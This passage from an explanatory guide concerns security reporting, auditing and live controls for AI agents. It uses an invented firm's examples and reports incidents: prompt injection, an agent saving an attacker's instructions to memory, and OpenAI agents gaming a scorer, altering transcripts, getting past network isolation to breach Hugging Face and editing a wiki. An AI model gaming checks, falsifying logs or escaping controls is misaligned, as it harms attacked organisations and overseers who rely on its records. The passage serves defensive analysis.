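Prompt injections can work the same way, as the ContextCrush attack did. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of workplace tasks in which agents often produced a correct result but also took an unauthorised action. In another study they cite, a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the attacker's instructions to its memory and recalled them later on other websites.

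A weekly schedule can split such an attack across several reports. Suppose an attacker posing as a supplier sends a new email address for its accounts department, and the invented assistant saves it. A week later, an employee approves a harmless email to that address and clicks "always allow". In the third week, another employee asks the assistant to send the supplier a contract, and it goes to the attacker. The three reports would show an ordinary memory entry, a new standing approval and an ordinary outgoing email.

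Before the assistant sends a confidential document, software could use the log's input lineage to trace the recipient's address back to the message in which it first appeared. Without that lineage, people can't realistically search for connections by hand, because the 5,820 sessions logged in a single week form almost 17 million pairs. Even when people know that something went wrong, they often can't use existing logs to find the step responsible. Shah and Kathrotia note that, on a benchmark of failures in systems with several agents, the best of three early methods identified that step in only 14.2% of cases. Those were ordinary failures, and an attacker who wants to hide the cause could make the step even harder to find.

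### Measures that become targets

When a firm rewards people for improving a figure, they may find ways to do so that don't improve security. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Suppose managers ask the invented firm's security team to reduce false alarms, and the team raises the input detector's threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. If the 20 copies of the fake newsletter scored 0.82, they would all reach the assistant. The report might show 200 flags, 18 of them real. Precision would have doubled from 4.5% to 9%, confirmed attacks would have fallen by more than half, and the review would have taken much less time. These figures would look better because the detector was letting more attacks through.

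Other targets have similar problems. A team can reduce the age of its open findings by accepting risks it should fix, or improve its result on seeded tests by tuning the detector to them. The firm can make this harder by pairing each measure with one that would get worse if a team manipulated the first. For example, it could report precision next to recall on secret tests, and reopened findings next to closed ones. Test results also need some caution because, as Rao and colleagues at NIST note, some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

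The Hugging Face attack is an extreme example of agents pursuing a score. In each test task, an agent had to break into software and retrieve a secret code as proof. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without breaking in. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had got the codes, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

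Security teams are in a very different position from these agents, but managers can also set them an impossible target, such as "no successful injections" for an assistant that reads strangers' mail. A team that can't meet the target honestly has a reason to look less carefully or to define a successful injection more narrowly.

The altered transcripts are also a warning for anyone who compiles reports from logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the 7% figure, although the two may refer to different records. Wijk and colleagues' review can't settle this, because they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their scope.

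### Authors who report on themselves

The people who write a security report often run the system it describes. They decide what counts as an incident, when to disclose it and how to describe it.

OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September 2026 that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A day earlier, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI opened the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down.

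Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI replied that there was no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour and promised to publish a framework. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September with six incident reports. None covered the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had notified the Australian agency six days earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI uses a slower process for cases that affect third parties, for security reasons.

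Such a delay is reasonable because publishing an unfixed weakness would help other attackers. But a reader of the six reports could easily have thought the list was complete. A report can avoid this without revealing details, for example by adding "We are withholding one incident until the affected organisation has fixed the weakness."

Self-reports can still include unflattering facts. OpenAI's technical report describes the decision not to stop the test on 27 June, and no outsider could have written that account without OpenAI's logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the same document to report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. But a company that admits one mistake may still not have disclosed others.

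Favourable claims need more evidence than unflattering ones. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It may be right, but it made this judgement after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if the responders had again let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule addresses the problem directly, but no public evidence yet shows how well it works.

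### Why live controls have to come first

Even a complete and accurate report describes events only after they have happened. Suppose the invented firm had relied on its weekly report and had no action check, and a standing approval let the assistant send email to the address in the calendar invitation. The report could have shown that email only after it was sent.

*Invented example. The same attack with and without a live control*

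| Time | With the action check | With only the weekly report |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 09:14 | The action check refuses the mail and raises an alert | The mail leaves with two contracts attached |
| Thursday, 09:40 | The analyst ends the session and blocks the sender | Nobody has noticed |
| Monday, 12:00 | The report describes an attempted leak | The report arrives almost 99 hours after the leak |

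On Monday the firm could still warn its customers and prevent a second leak, but it couldn't get the contracts back.

A real attack can go much further in that time. OpenAI's agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several of the company's computer clusters. A report at noon on Monday would have come almost 44 hours after the first command, even though a weekend attack is the best case for a Monday report.

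| Measure | What it does | When it acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking | Refuses content or actions that a detector or rule recognises | Before the model reads the text or the action runs | The attack looks ordinary |
| Narrow permissions | Refuse every action outside a fixed limit, whatever prompted it | Before the action runs | The attacker uses an action that is still allowed |
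| Isolation | Keeps a hijacked agent away from other systems | Whenever the agent tries to connect | A shared service offers a way out |
| Weekly report | Shows patterns, repeated failures and unresolved risks | Days later | Nobody logged, recognised or acted on the event |

Isolation failed in this way at OpenAI. On 9 July, network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then found a way through Artifactory, which had to stay available because agents used it to install packages. OpenAI concludes that a firm needs several independent controls.

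The best argument for keeping the report is that controls can fail without anybody noticing. Someone who reads it every week may spot a permission that has been widened, a test that no longer passes or a series of refused connections. But a firm with money for only one measure should narrow the agent's permissions rather than build a report, because narrow permissions limit the damage from attacks that neither the detector nor the reviewer recognises.

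### What an outside auditor could verify

An independent auditor can test many of the report's statements, but some uncertainty will remain about each of them.

*Invented example. Auditing the report for 9–15 November*

| Statement | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Logs covered 5,820 of 6,000 sessions | Compare the logs with the model supplier's bill and the mail server's records | Whether staff use agents that nobody has listed |
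| The input detector withheld 838 items | Rerun the query and check the log against a hash held by a third party | Whether the harness recorded events truthfully |
| 38 of those items were injections | Label a random sample of the flags again | Mistakes outside the sample |
| The detector caught 95 of 100 seeded tests | Plant new tests without warning the security team | How it handles kinds of attack that the auditor didn't think of |
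| There is no evidence that data left the firm | Search mail and network records for outgoing data | Whether data left by a route without records |

A sample of labels can contain no mistakes even if the firm has mislabeled many real attacks as harmless. If the auditor rereads 100 of the 800 flags that the firm called harmless and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. That would mean 24 missed attacks, compared with the 38 that the firm reported.

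The METR review shows what access an auditor needs and how the terms can limit the result. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. In return, they could describe the scope and terms of the review, and they state at the top of the report that no unexplained redaction was important to their conclusions.

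The later visits were necessary partly because the first sets of transcripts were incomplete. To its credit, OpenAI supplied broader sets when told of the problem, but an auditor with a fixed two-day contract might have had to stop before receiving them. The auditor should therefore choose the sample and find out how the firm assembled the data.

Money and goodwill can influence an auditor too. METR took no payment, although the review used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. At the invented firm, the risk owner should hire the auditor and receive the findings directly, so that the security team can't edit criticism of its work.

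METR has since called for deeper independent investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. A firm that rents its model can't answer the training question, so its auditor would have to rely on the supplier for that.

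Existing assurance schemes cover the firm's general controls better than they cover the figures in its report. A SOC 2 Type 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assesses their risks. An auditor working under either scheme might check that the weekly report exists and that somebody acts on it. But neither scheme defines an injection attempt or sets a minimum recall for detectors, so the auditor could confirm only that the invented firm had counted its 39 attempts correctly by its own rules.
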